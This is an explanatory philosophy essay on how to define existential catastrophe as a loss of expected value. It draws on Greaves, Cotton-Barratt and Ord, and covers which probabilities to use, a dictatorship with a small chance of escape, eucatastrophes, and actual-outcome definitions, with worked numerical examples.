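# Existential catastrophe as loss of expected value: which probabilities, and what imaging them does

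## What the definition says and the terms it uses

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event about as bad for humanity's whole future. Philosophers and risk analysts use the term mostly in discussions of nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Wim Naudé of RWTH Aachen University traces the related term "existential risk" to *Existential risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper covered extinction and also other threats that could destroy the potential of intelligent life from Earth, roughly what its future could still be.

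Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tried to make "about as bad" more precise by defining existential catastrophe in terms of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023; published in *The Monist* in 2024), Hilary Greaves then worked through what such a definition has to specify before anyone can apply it.

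Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that the rival definitions usually classify the same risks as existential and differ only in more unusual scenarios. Greaves thinks it plausible that even a tiny reduction in the probability of existential catastrophes would do a great deal of good in expectation, and that preventing them should therefore be among humanity's top priorities. If she is right, the choice of definition still matters, because it partly determines which events people work to prevent.

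### Risk and catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event, and an existential risk is the chance that such an event happens. If an asteroid strikes the Earth and wipes out intelligent life, the strike is the catastrophe, and the risk is the probability, before the strike, that it would happen. Humanity can face an existential risk for centuries without ever suffering the catastrophe.

*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Convergence Analysis' survey of existing definitions, lists the distinction between an existential risk and an existential catastrophe among those that are arguably obvious but still often overlooked. It is easy to overlook because the best-known definitions of the two terms are nearly identical. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's later wording, which defines a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's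 long-term potential and a risk as anything that threatens that destruction.

The distinction needs more care once expected value comes in, because probability is then used in two ways. Suppose specialists put the chance of a global war this century at 5% and agree that the war would cut the expected value of humanity's future by 80%. The 5% is the size of the risk. Whether the war would be an existential catastrophe depends on the 80%, which would hardly change if the chance of war were one in a million. But the 80% also depends on probabilities, because some of the futures that could follow the war are good and some are dreadful, and expected value weights each by how likely it is.

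### Why extinction is too narrow a test

Cotton-Barratt and Ord begin with the simplest definition, on which an existential catastrophe is any event that ends the existence of our descendants. They like this definition because it is crisp, and they recommend the plain phrase "extinction risk" wherever it is adequate.

Greaves argues that the definition needs several changes even if it is meant to cover only extinction. It has to specify premature extinction, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. It also should not be limited to *Homo sapiens*. If our descendants evolved into a new species, or another kind of being replaced us, this need not be a loss, provided the successors had the two features that she thinks make humans special among the species now on Earth: a high capacity for well-being, and the intelligence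 that lets a species raise its own numbers and living standards and perhaps settle other planets. People who left an uninhabitable Earth and lived well elsewhere would have escaped the catastrophe, but the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not count as avoiding it.

She settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". In her later definitions, "humanity" is shorthand for that kind of life, and Ord uses the word in a similarly broad way.

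The repaired version still leaves out events that worry the same analysts for the same reasons. Greaves gives three cases in which humanity survives:

- A nuclear war or a pandemic kills most people. The survivors live at subsistence level, and advanced technological civilisation never returns.
- A totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, and most people who live afterwards have very poor lives.
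- Extreme climate change permanently and massively lowers the number of people the Earth can support at any one time, without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

In all three cases, the total welfare of everyone still to live falls massively, because there are fewer people, their lives are worse, or both. A test for extinction alone would miss these cases.

The extinction definition can also date the catastrophe wrongly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a regime that controls the Earth through mass surveillance, with no chance of escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano erupts, agriculture fails for decades and everyone dies. The definition counts the eruption as the existential catastrophe, but by then there was little left to lose, and most of the damage was done when the regime took over.

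Extinction is still a useful concept. The review article *Extinction of the human species*, in the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, treats existential risk as a term closely related to extinction risk and keeps Bostrom's wording for it. Greaves instead uses extinction as a benchmark, defining an existential catastrophe as any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not humanity dies out. The benchmark works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some ethicists deny.

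### The definition, part by part

The 2015 version of the definition applies "existential catastrophe" to any event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Greaves's preferred version covers any event that brings about "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value ...". She stipulates that the fraction is relative to a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly, and that the probabilities are evidential, meaning that they depend on what the available evidence supports. She also stipulates that "brings about" refers to counterfactual imaging, a particular way of supposing that the event happens.

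Cotton-Barratt and Ord use *value* to mean whatever we care about and want in the world, so people with different ethical views can use the same definition. Greaves uses *expected* value because orthodox decision theory does, but says that anyone who favours another way of valuing uncertain prospects can substitute it throughout.

Take an outlook with three possible futures. There is a 70% chance of a flourishing future worth 100, a 20% chance of a diminished one worth 20, and a 10% chance of early extinction, worth 0. The expected value is

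0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 74.

No possible future is worth 74. The number describes the prospect, and it can fall while every future on the list remains possible.

Greaves added the phrase *of humanity* to the 2015 wording. She identifies the value of humanity's future with the amount that would be lost if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct (supposition X). This value includes effects on other animals that depend on whether humanity continues, but not the pleasures of aliens we never meet, which would occur anyway. Because the extinction in X is painless, the measurement excludes the suffering of the dying.

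Adding some happy aliens to the example shows what goes wrong without the phrase. Their lives are worth 500 on the same scale, whatever happens to us. The three futures are now worth 600, 520 and 500, and the expected value is 574. Immediate human extinction would reduce it to 500, a loss of about 13%. Read literally, the 2015 wording would not count human extinction as an existential catastrophe, because 13% is not a large fraction. On Greaves's reading, the value at stake is 574 − 500 = 74, as before, and extinction destroys all of it. Because she measures a difference, the result doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is.

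*A large fraction* is a number α (alpha), less than 1. Greaves suggests that 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this imprecision because the concept of an existential catastrophe is itself vague about how large the loss must be, and a definition should reflect that.

*Permanent* means that the loss lasts for the rest of humanity's future. This is a separate condition, and the formula below has no term for it.

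### The test as a formula

Let V be the value of each possible world, where a possible world is a complete way that history could go, and let p be the probabilities of those worlds. E[V,p] is then the expected value as things stand. Write p_C for the probabilities on the supposition that some event C happens, and p_X for the probabilities on the supposition of immediate, painless extinction. C passes the test for an existential catastrophe if

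E[V,p] − E[V,p_C] > α(E[V,p] − E[V,p_X]).

The loss from C is the expected value as things stand minus what it would be on the supposition that C happens. Everything there was to lose is the expected value as things stand minus what it would be on the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once. C is an existential catastrophe if the loss is more than the fraction α of everything there was to lose.

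In the example without aliens, E[V,p] is 74 and E[V,p_X] is 0, so there are 74 units to lose. To count as an existential catastrophe, an event must reduce expected value by more than 37 units at α = 50%, or more than 66.6 at α = 90%. The table applies this test to four events, using invented chances for the futures worth 100, 20 and 0.

| Supposed event | Chances of 100 / 20 / 0 | Expected value | Loss | Share of 74 |
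|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional war with a long aftermath | 50% / 30% / 20% | 56 | 18 | 24% |
| Global war, recovery uncertain | 30% / 20% / 50% | 34 | 40 | 54% |
| Collapse without recovery | 0% / 80% / 20% | 16 | 58 | 78% |
| Immediate, painless extinction | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0 | 74 | 100% |

With a threshold of 50%, the global war counts as an existential catastrophe, although it leaves a 30% chance that everything turns out well. The regional war does not count, though it removes 18 units, nearly a quarter of humanity's expected value. That is a terrible loss by any ordinary standard, so an event can be well worth preventing even if it fails the test.

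At a threshold of 90%, only extinction still qualifies. Collapse without recovery does not, although it is the first of the three cases that the broader definition was supposed to include. Whether this counts against the 90% threshold depends on the value one gives to the diminished future. With the same chances, collapse meets that threshold if the diminished future is worth less than about 9. Someone who expects a flourishing humanity to settle much of space might well value a subsistence world at far less than that, but someone who expects humanity to stay on one planet might not, and would then have reason to prefer the lower threshold.

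The loss can also exceed the entire initial expected value. If an event guaranteed a future of widespread misery worth −50, the expected value would fall by 124, which is 168% of the loss from extinction. Such an event would count as an existential catastrophe at any α.

### Three kinds of probability

The 70%, 20% and 10% used so far were assumed. In any real use, they need a source, and "probability" can mean at least three things.

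A *subjective credence* is how confident a particular person actually is. An *evidential probability* is how likely a proposition is on a given body of evidence, whatever anyone believes. An *objective chance* is a feature of the world, independent of anyone's evidence. The three can differ when someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it with a hand. A gambler on a lucky streak is 80% sure that the coin shows heads, so his credence is 80%. The evidential probability, given the evidence available to him, is 50%. The objective chance of heads was 50% before the toss, but it is now either 100% or 0% because the coin has landed.

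Credences are the easiest of the three to find out but the least suited to the definition. Greaves remarks that a bad day, or a tingle in the little finger, might make someone massively more pessimistic about humanity's prospects. That person's expected value for the future could drop from 74 to 30 overnight without any change in those prospects, and it would be absurd to call the bad day an existential catastrophe. Evidential probabilities avoid this problem because a mood is not evidence about the fate of humanity.

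According to the uniqueness hypothesis, any body of evidence permits exactly one rational set of degrees of belief. Greaves finds the discussion simpler if the hypothesis is true but does not rely on it. If it is false, an event may count as an existential catastrophe on one permissible set of probabilities but not on another.

Evidence also varies between people and over time, so Greaves ties the probabilities to a time and an evaluator, the person or group whose evidence determines them. She leaves open who the evaluator is, which might be whoever is speaking or humanity as a whole at a given date.

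Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on whose probabilities are used. Suppose a second evaluator has seen reports that make the diminished future likelier, so she assigns the three futures probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Her expected value is 48. She agrees with the first evaluator that a global war would reduce expected value to 34. By his probabilities, the war removes 40 out of 74, which makes it an existential catastrophe at α = 50%. By hers, it removes only 14 out of 48, which is below the threshold. Their verdicts differ because she expects less value than he does if the war doesn't happen. Greaves accepts that an event's status is relative to an evaluator in this way.

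The definition would not depend on anyone's evidence if its probabilities were objective chances. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they have "objective probabilities" in mind, but that phrase could also cover evidential probabilities, which are objective in the sense that a person can be wrong about what the evidence supports.

### Two questions the wording leaves open

The phrase "loss of expected value" therefore doesn't specify whose probabilities the definition uses, or which kind. It also doesn't specify how an event produces the loss. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write "causes" and Greaves writes "brings about", but both verbs are less clear than they look when the thing lost is an average over possible futures. The value of each possible world is fixed, so an event can lower the expected value only by moving probability from better worlds to worse ones. There is more than one way to understand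 that move, though the table above lists the chances after each event as if there were only one way to arrive at them.

Greaves distinguishes three readings. On the temporal reading, the probabilities change over time because the event has happened. The other two readings only suppose the event, with no lapse of time. Conditioning rules out the worlds in which the event does not occur and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Imaging moves the probability of each excluded world to the worlds that would have been actual had the event happened.

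The two questions have to be answered together. Greaves argues that evidential probabilities require conditioning or imaging, while objective chances can be used with the temporal reading. She prefers evidential probabilities with imaging, but acknowledges that her argument for this combination is not conclusive.

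## A dictatorship with a small chance of escape: potential or expected value

Most writers on existential risk define an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential and do not mention expected value. They most often quote Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and explained that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures".

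Definitions by potential and by expected value agree about most cases, but they seem to disagree about a dictatorship that humanity will probably, but not certainly, never escape.

### With and without a way out

Cotton-Barratt and Ord test Bostrom's definition on two imagined regimes. In Example A, the inescapable surveillance state lasts until a supervolcano kills everyone. The takeover permanently destroys humanity's potential, so Bostrom's definition correctly places the catastrophe at that moment.

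In Example B, a totalitarian regime also takes control of the Earth, but there is a slight chance that humanity will escape. Bostrom's definition leaves unclear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. If it is not, the concept leaves out something we should try to avoid for the same reasons as the takeover in Example A. If it is, and humanity later escapes and recovers, then a supposedly permanent loss was not permanent. One could wait to see whether humanity escapes, as a definition based on actual outcomes requires. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead conclude that potential isn't binary, because the takeover reduces it without eliminating it.

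Greaves gives a sharper version, which she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". The regime's structure and advanced technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is around a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. She thinks the escape hatch is good but far too small to stop the takeover from being an existential catastrophe. Ord's own definition allows for this, since he includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery", provided that very little of humanity's potential remains (quoted by Convergence Analysis).

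The 1% has to be the chance of recovery, not just the chance that the regime ends. In a passage of *The precipice* quoted in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022), Ord says that such dystopias must end eventually, but that humanity would then be much more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to fulfil its potential. Example A ends this way.

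### Three things "potential" could mean

To compare the possible meanings, suppose that a free future is worth 100, a dictatorship that lasts to the end is worth 2, and immediate extinction is worth 0. Suppose also that a free future is certain before the takeover and that a successful overthrow restores its full value. Only the 1% comes from Greaves. Neither she nor Cotton-Barratt and Ord assign values to the outcomes or make the calculations below.

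On one reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it. Potential might then fall but could never rise, since a future that was once impossible presumably can't become possible later. Greaves compares this to a person who stays home from a party where they would have met a soulmate, and so perhaps loses forever the life they would have had together.

She doubts that any future becomes strictly impossible. The two people might still meet some other way. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. If possibilities like that count, extinction does not reduce humanity's potential either.

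The dictatorship example is a problem for defining existential catastrophe as loss of potential, and it doesn't depend on exotic physics. Because there is a 1% chance of overthrow, a future worth 100 is still possible after the takeover. Humanity's potential is therefore 100 both before and after the takeover.

One could reply that only "live" possibilities should count, meaning those with a realistic chance of coming true. Greaves answers that this distinction must depend on how large the probabilities are, which leads naturally to expected value. With a cutoff, a small change in probability can also change the verdict abruptly. Suppose we ignore any future with a probability below 2%. Potential then stays at 100 if the chance of overthrow is 2.1% but falls to 2 if it is 1.9%. The expected value after the takeover only falls from 4.06 to 3.86, which better reflects how similar the two situations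 are.

**Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can.** This measure is the expected value of the future on the condition that humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves finds it, like the previous measure, in an endnote to *The precipice*. It has some appeal because, in ordinary speech, a talented student who never works has wasted her potential but hasn't lost it. Convergence Analysis similarly distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well.

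Greaves objects that many of the worst scenarios worry us precisely because we do not expect humanity to act well in them. Suppose a perfectly coordinated uprising would succeed 60% of the time, but surveillance and fear make coordination so unlikely that the overall chance of overthrow is only 1%. If humanity follows the best policy, the expected value is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 2 = 60.8.

The takeover then removes only 39% of humanity's potential, which is too little to count as an existential catastrophe at α = 50%. The calculation no longer includes the surveillance, which is the main reason the regime is so dangerous. If "humanity" includes the dictators, the result is even worse, because the best policy would be for them to resign at once, and the takeover would then involve no loss of potential. So this measure may be useful for asking what humanity could achieve, but it is a poor guide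 to which events to prevent.

**Expected value.** The remaining option is to weigh every future by how likely it actually is. After the takeover, the expected value is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98.

The takeover has removed 97% of humanity's expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe at either of the thresholds that Greaves suggests.

Greaves concludes that defining existential catastrophe by potential is fine in principle, but that potential, properly understood, is expected value. The two kinds of definition are then theoretically equivalent, and she finds it less confusing to use expected value directly. Her argument shows that expected value handles a small chance of escape better than the two alternatives do. It doesn't show that everyone who writes about potential means expected value, and Ord, for one, declined to say that he did.

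### Why Ord leaves the word open

Convergence Analysis reports that Ord says in *The precipice* that he makes "a deliberate choice" not to define precisely how the set of possible futures determines our potential. Ord considers some candidates in the endnote that Greaves cites, but the book's definition does not depend on any of them.

Part of the case for this is in a talk Ord gave in London in 2019, before the book came out. He described lost potential as a shrinking set of futures. Extinction leaves only one possibility, a world without human flourishing. A civilisation that collapses beyond repair has only "a narrow range of meager options", and a "world in chains" under a permanent totalitarian regime has only terrible ones.

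He then gave five moral grounds for caring about this. A catastrophe would harm everyone alive at the time. It would also destroy a future far longer than the present, and it would betray the generations who built what we inherited. Running the risk would show that humanity lacks patience, prudence and wisdom. Finally, Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life. People who accept only one of these grounds can still agree that humanity should protect its potential.

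A definition by expected value is less neutral, though the difference is easy to exaggerate. It presupposes no particular list of goods, but it does require that we can put whatever we care about on a single numerical scale and that it makes sense to multiply those numbers by probabilities. Someone concerned with loyalty to past generations, or with humanity's lack of prudence, may not think in those terms. In an online discussion of the report by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, one commenter accepted their definition but said that it needs translating before it has any practical meaning, whereas "potential" works across many value systems and is easier to apply.

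Vagueness about potential does no harm in Example A, because no good future remains on any of the three readings. It matters in the escape-hatch case, where the same takeover destroys 0%, 39% or 97% of humanity's potential, depending on the reading. Ord's remark about remote chances of recovery settles that case by stipulation, but leaves open how remote the chance must be. Deciding that requires weighing the chance of recovery against the value of recovering, and expected value is the standard way to do so.

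### Whether closing the hatch is a second catastrophe

Suppose the regime survives for a century and then something ends all hope of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say two existential catastrophes have then occurred. Humanity lost most of its expected value at the takeover, and most of the remainder when the chance of escape disappeared.

With the values above, only the takeover qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Ending the chance of escape reduces expected value from 2.98 to 2, a loss of 33% of what remained, which is below even the 50% threshold. The chance of escape contributed less to expected value than the near-certainty of continued life under the regime, even though that life is poor.

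The result depends on how likely escape was to begin with. In the table, the value of a lasting dictatorship stays at 2 and only the chance of escape changes.

| Chance of escape | Expected value after takeover | Loss from takeover | Further loss when escape becomes impossible, as a share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.98 | 97% | 33% |
| 10% | 11.8 | 88% | 83% |
| 40% | 41.2 | 59% | 95% |
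| 60% | 60.8 | 39% | 97% |

At α = 50%, there are two catastrophes if the chance of escape is 10% or 40%. If it is 60%, only the closing of the hatch is a catastrophe. So there are two catastrophes in a fairly wide range of cases, but the "slight chance" that Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe doesn't guarantee this.

The 2015 verdict also depends on the value of the dictatorship, d. If a free future is worth 100 and the chance of escape is 1%, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × d, and losing that chance lowers it by 0.01 × (100 − d). This loss is more than half of the expected value only if d is below about 0.99, so the verdict holds at the lower threshold only if life under the regime is worth less than 1% of a free future. At α = 90%, d would have to be below about 0.11.

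Cotton-Barratt and Ord could well accept that condition. Someone who expects a free humanity to settle much of the galaxy may think that a dictatorship confined to the Earth would have far less than 1% of that future's value. Ord's description of an unrecoverable dystopia as having "little or no value" suggests the same view. But *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, notes that a society under a permanent dictator could be anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. If it were worth 60, the takeover would not be an existential catastrophe at α = 50%, even with no chance of escape.

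If the dictatorship is instead worse than extinction, with a value of −2, the expected value after the takeover is −0.98. The takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe, since it removes more expected value than extinction would have. But humanity then has no positive expected value left, so it makes no sense to ask what fraction of it the next event destroys.

### Escape as a eucatastrophe

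If the regime falls, which has a 1% chance of happening, expected value rises from 2.98 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event like this an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope", the counterpart of existential risk. Greaves defines a eucatastrophe as an event that increases expected value by an amount comparable to or greater than the existing expected value of humanity's future. The fall of the regime qualifies, because the gain of 97.02 is about 33 times the previous expected value of 2.98.

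This removes the awkwardness in Example B. The takeover was an existential catastrophe and, on the evidence available at the time, worth almost any sacrifice to avoid. A eucatastrophe then made up for it. The later escape doesn't show that people were wrong to call the takeover a catastrophe, provided that "permanent" in Greaves's definition describes how the whole future looked at the time of the takeover, not how long the regime lasted.

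Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life was a eucatastrophe, and perhaps also the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence. They also count passing any "great filter", a step that was unlikely beforehand and necessary for a flourishing civilisation. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible past example, and space settlement, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI as possible future ones.

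Under Bostrom's definition, which compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe would already be a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this, but they still defend the new term because people find it easier to think about things that happen than about things that don't. It is clearer to say that a planet where life could have begun, but never did, missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

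They also think that the two terms correspond to two strategies, averting specific threats and making the world robustly prepared for whatever comes. Greaves finds the second correspondence obscure, because preparing for future dangers is also a way of reducing existential risk. She gives an abstract model in which the two aims coincide. Let S be a proposition that would make the future far better if true, and suppose that the future would still be far better than extinction if S were false. If the future is worth 100 with S and 20 without it, and each case has a probability of 50%, the expected value is 60. Supposing that S is true raises this by 40, and supposing that it is false lowers it by 40. Making S more likely therefore both increases existential hope and reduces existential risk.

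The two aims diverge if S is already close to certain or close to impossible, or if only one of the two outcomes is naturally an event. For example, founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is not, however much value would be lost.

### The dispute over the threshold

Some of these verdicts depend on α, which is a matter of choice. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as leaving the thresholds vague while insisting that the greater part of our potential must be gone, and it proposes adding "the vast majority" to his definition. Both phrases fit a threshold of 90% better than one of 50%. Convergence Analysis would class smaller lasting losses as "non-existential trajectory changes", which it warns may still be important.

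All sides measure the loss as a proportion, which is a substantive choice. Galaxies move beyond humanity's reach every year, an immense loss in absolute terms. Ord puts the proportion at about one part in five billion a year and says the relative reduction is what matters. At that rate, a delay of ten million years would lose humanity only about 0.2% of what it could reach.

Arepo doubts that there should be a threshold. Categories suit things that differ in kind, such as plants and animals, and are less useful for things that differ mainly in size, such as mountains and hills. A civilisation could spread through the universe and last to the end of time but have much lower welfare than it might have had, and it is unclear how much lower welfare must be to count as an existential catastrophe. The line between recoverable and unrecoverable states is also unclear. If "unrecoverable" means that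 success is improbable, we may already be in an unrecoverable state on some estimates of the risk of premature extinction.

Vagueness alone isn't a strong objection, since many useful concepts have borderline cases. A more serious problem is that losses below the threshold can add up to a loss above it. Suppose that one event removes 40% of humanity's expected value and another later removes 40% of the remainder. Expected value falls from 100 to 60 and then to 36. Humanity has lost 64%, but neither event is an existential catastrophe at α = 50%. We could count the whole sequence as one event, and Convergence Analysis allows for slow, unnoticed catastrophes. But then whether an existential catastrophe has occurred depends on how we divide history into events, even though the division doesn't change how much humanity has lost.

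### A tiny chance of an enormous future

Expected value also gives great weight to unlikely futures if they are valuable enough. In the online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, one commenter objected that a small chance of something enormously good can skew the whole expectation. An event that rules out that outcome then removes most of the expected value, and the commenter was not sure that this counted as a catastrophe.

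Suppose there is a 99.9% chance of a good future on Earth worth 100 and a 0.1% chance of a future across the galaxy worth 1,000,000. The expected value is about 1,100. An event that rules out settling the galaxy reduces the expected value to 100, a loss of 91%. The event therefore passes the test even at α = 90%, although it doesn't change the most probable future.

The respondent in that discussion accepts this result and says Bostrom has exactly this set-up in mind, because humanity has a small chance of colonising the galaxy and beyond, and that chance accounts for much of our expected value. On this view, getting stuck on a path without further progress should normally count as a catastrophe even if billions of people go on living good lives.

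Whether that is convincing depends mostly on how much better the galactic future is. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people at any one time, free to live as they like. Intuitively, no possible future is so good that we should give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Anyone who shares that intuition and reasons by expected value can't value any future at more than 1,000 times the utopia. If the likely future on Earth in the example is this utopia, losing a 0.1% chance of the best possible future then removes at most slightly less than half of the total expected value, which is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold. So the objection counts more against particular ways of valuing enormous futures than against the definition, which leaves whoever applies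 it to decide how to value them.

### Futures that survive but fall far short

Since 2025, several writers have argued that the yes-or-no category draws attention away from much of what is at stake. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) separates surviving, which means avoiding futures of roughly zero value, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if we survive. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would then gain 20% × 10% = 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible, given survival, would gain 80% × 90% = 72%, which is 36 times as much. He thinks the strongest argument against his view is tractability, because it is less clear what anyone can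 do to improve flourishing.

His numbers also show that it matters whether we identify potential with expected value. If the best feasible future is worth 100, expected value today is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Suppose an event guarantees that humanity survives, but with a future worth exactly 10. If potential is the best future still possible, it falls from 100 to 10, and the event is an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord reaching a similar verdict, that merely locking in the current state of civilisation would count if our potential greatly exceeds it. But expected value rises from 8 to 10, so on Greaves's definition the event is a slight improvement.

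A defender of expected value can say that this is the right answer, because the 8 already includes whatever chance humanity had of doing better. But people who use "potential" to express how far we are likely to fall short of the best would lose something by accepting her equivalence. Current usage gives them little support. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* suggests that in practice "existential catastrophe" often means being locked into a future of nearly zero value, and a future worth 10% of the best is well above that.

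*Beyond Existential Risk* turns the point into an objection to Bostrom's "maxipok" principle, which tells altruists to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Suppose that a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would also make the whole future 5% less valuable by locking in more authoritarian control. The article splits the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value if we do avoid it, with the subscript x for the action and b for the baseline. The change in expected value is

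(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

If an unharmed future is worth 100, the world government adds (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 to expected value through greater safety and subtracts 1 × (100 − 95) = 5 through a worse future. The net loss of 4 is about 4% of expected value, far too little to make the world government an existential catastrophe. Maxipok therefore recommends it even though it does more harm than good.

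Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, as Arepo points out, and a rule of thumb can still be useful despite a counterexample. How often it misleads depends on how the values of likely futures are distributed. Bostrom himself said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of a change of heart. If such futures are likely, many likely futures will be neither close to the best nor close to worthless, and the amount of expected value an event removes will often matter more than whether it passes the threshold.

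## A kind act with a terrible consequence: actual or expected loss

Greaves also considers a definition without probabilities, on which an event is an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes humanity to lose most of the value of its future. In her test case, someone helps a stranger cross the road. This kind act changes who is later born and, by a route nobody could have predicted, brings about a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later.

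### How a short delay changes who is born

The example is more realistic than it sounds. Greaves's earlier paper *Cluelessness* (2016) describes someone who stops on the way home from work to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both people reach every place at slightly different times. They delay some passers-by and speed up others, which affects which other people meet. Some of the people affected will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a consequence of stopping to help.

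The philosopher James Lenman gave a well-known historical version in 2000, which Derek Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In what is now southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus, a bandit named Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Lenman supposes that she was an ancestor of Hitler, which would make Richard's mercy one of the causes of the deaths of Hitler's victims.

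Greaves argues that the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation, so such effects don't die away as some philosophers have hoped. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero. With a million effects, the average distance is about 800. So the long-run effects of helping someone across a road are probably much larger than the benefit to the person helped, but nobody can tell whether they are good or bad.

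### What the actual-outcome definition implies

On this definition, as Greaves words it, an existential catastrophe is an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the *value* of humanity's future. The extinction baseline stays the same.

Suppose, as before, that a free future is worth 100, a lasting dictatorship 2 and extinction 0. If humanity would have remained free had nobody helped the stranger, then helping reduced the value of humanity's future from 100 to 2. That loss exceeds both thresholds Greaves suggests, so helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe.

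She finds it "arguably a little strange" to call this act a catastrophe. It seems more natural to say that a harmless act happened to cause one. But she says the verdict might be correct, since nothing objectionable obviously follows from it.

In particular, it doesn't follow that anyone should prevent people from helping strangers. Suppose the chance of a permanent dictatorship within a century is 10% whether or not the stranger gets help, and that what would happen with the help is independent of what would happen without it. There are then four possibilities.

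| If someone helps | If nobody helps | Chance | Loss from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free future | Free future | 81% | 0 |
| Dictatorship | Free future | 9% | 98 |
| Free future | Dictatorship | 9% | −98 |
| Dictatorship | Dictatorship | 1% | 0 |

There is a 9% chance that helping would lead to a dictatorship that humanity would otherwise have avoided, and a 9% chance that walking past would. Someone who wanted to avoid causing an existential catastrophe would have no reason to prefer either.

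The expected-value definition also still treats existential risk as a probability. Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of a totalitarian takeover from 10% to 5%, and that 99% of such takeovers would last. The treaty would halve the existential risk from takeovers under both definitions. The risk would fall from 9.9% to 4.95% under the actual-outcome definition, which counts only the takeovers that last, and from 10% to 5% under the expected-value definition, which also counts the few that humanity later escapes.

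A more awkward result is that one dictatorship would turn millions of trivial acts into existential catastrophes. If the dictatorship arrives, the figures in the table imply a 90% chance that it would not have arrived without this act of help. The same is true of almost every other act at the time that changed who was later born, such as missing a bus or stopping to tie a shoelace. Counting so many acts as catastrophes makes the category much less useful for picking out the events that matter, though it doesn't multiply the risk, because all of these catastrophes happen in the same 10% of possible histories.

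### Knowing that a catastrophe has happened

The definition also makes it hard to know whether an existential catastrophe has occurred. Greaves imagines an AI-assisted global takeover that seems very likely to be permanent. People speaking soon afterwards would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but if there were a 1% chance of escaping the regime, they could say only that the takeover was about 99% likely to be one.

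This uncertainty could last as long as the regime does, because only the end of humanity would conclusively confirm the description, although an early escape would show that it was wrong.

That is a drawback, though perhaps not a large one. We use the word "fatal" in a similar way. A doctor may be almost sure that a wound is fatal, but if the patient recovers, it was not. The word is still useful, and doctors can still try to prevent wounds that are likely to be fatal.

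Alan Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises a deeper problem. He criticises the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but the actual-outcome definition relies on the same comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. Hájek thinks it absurd to insist that if you had gone to the pub, the next coin someone tossed would have landed heads, and equally absurd to insist on tails. Conceptions also depend partly on chance, so there is no fact about who would have been born either, or about how good the next thousand years would have been.

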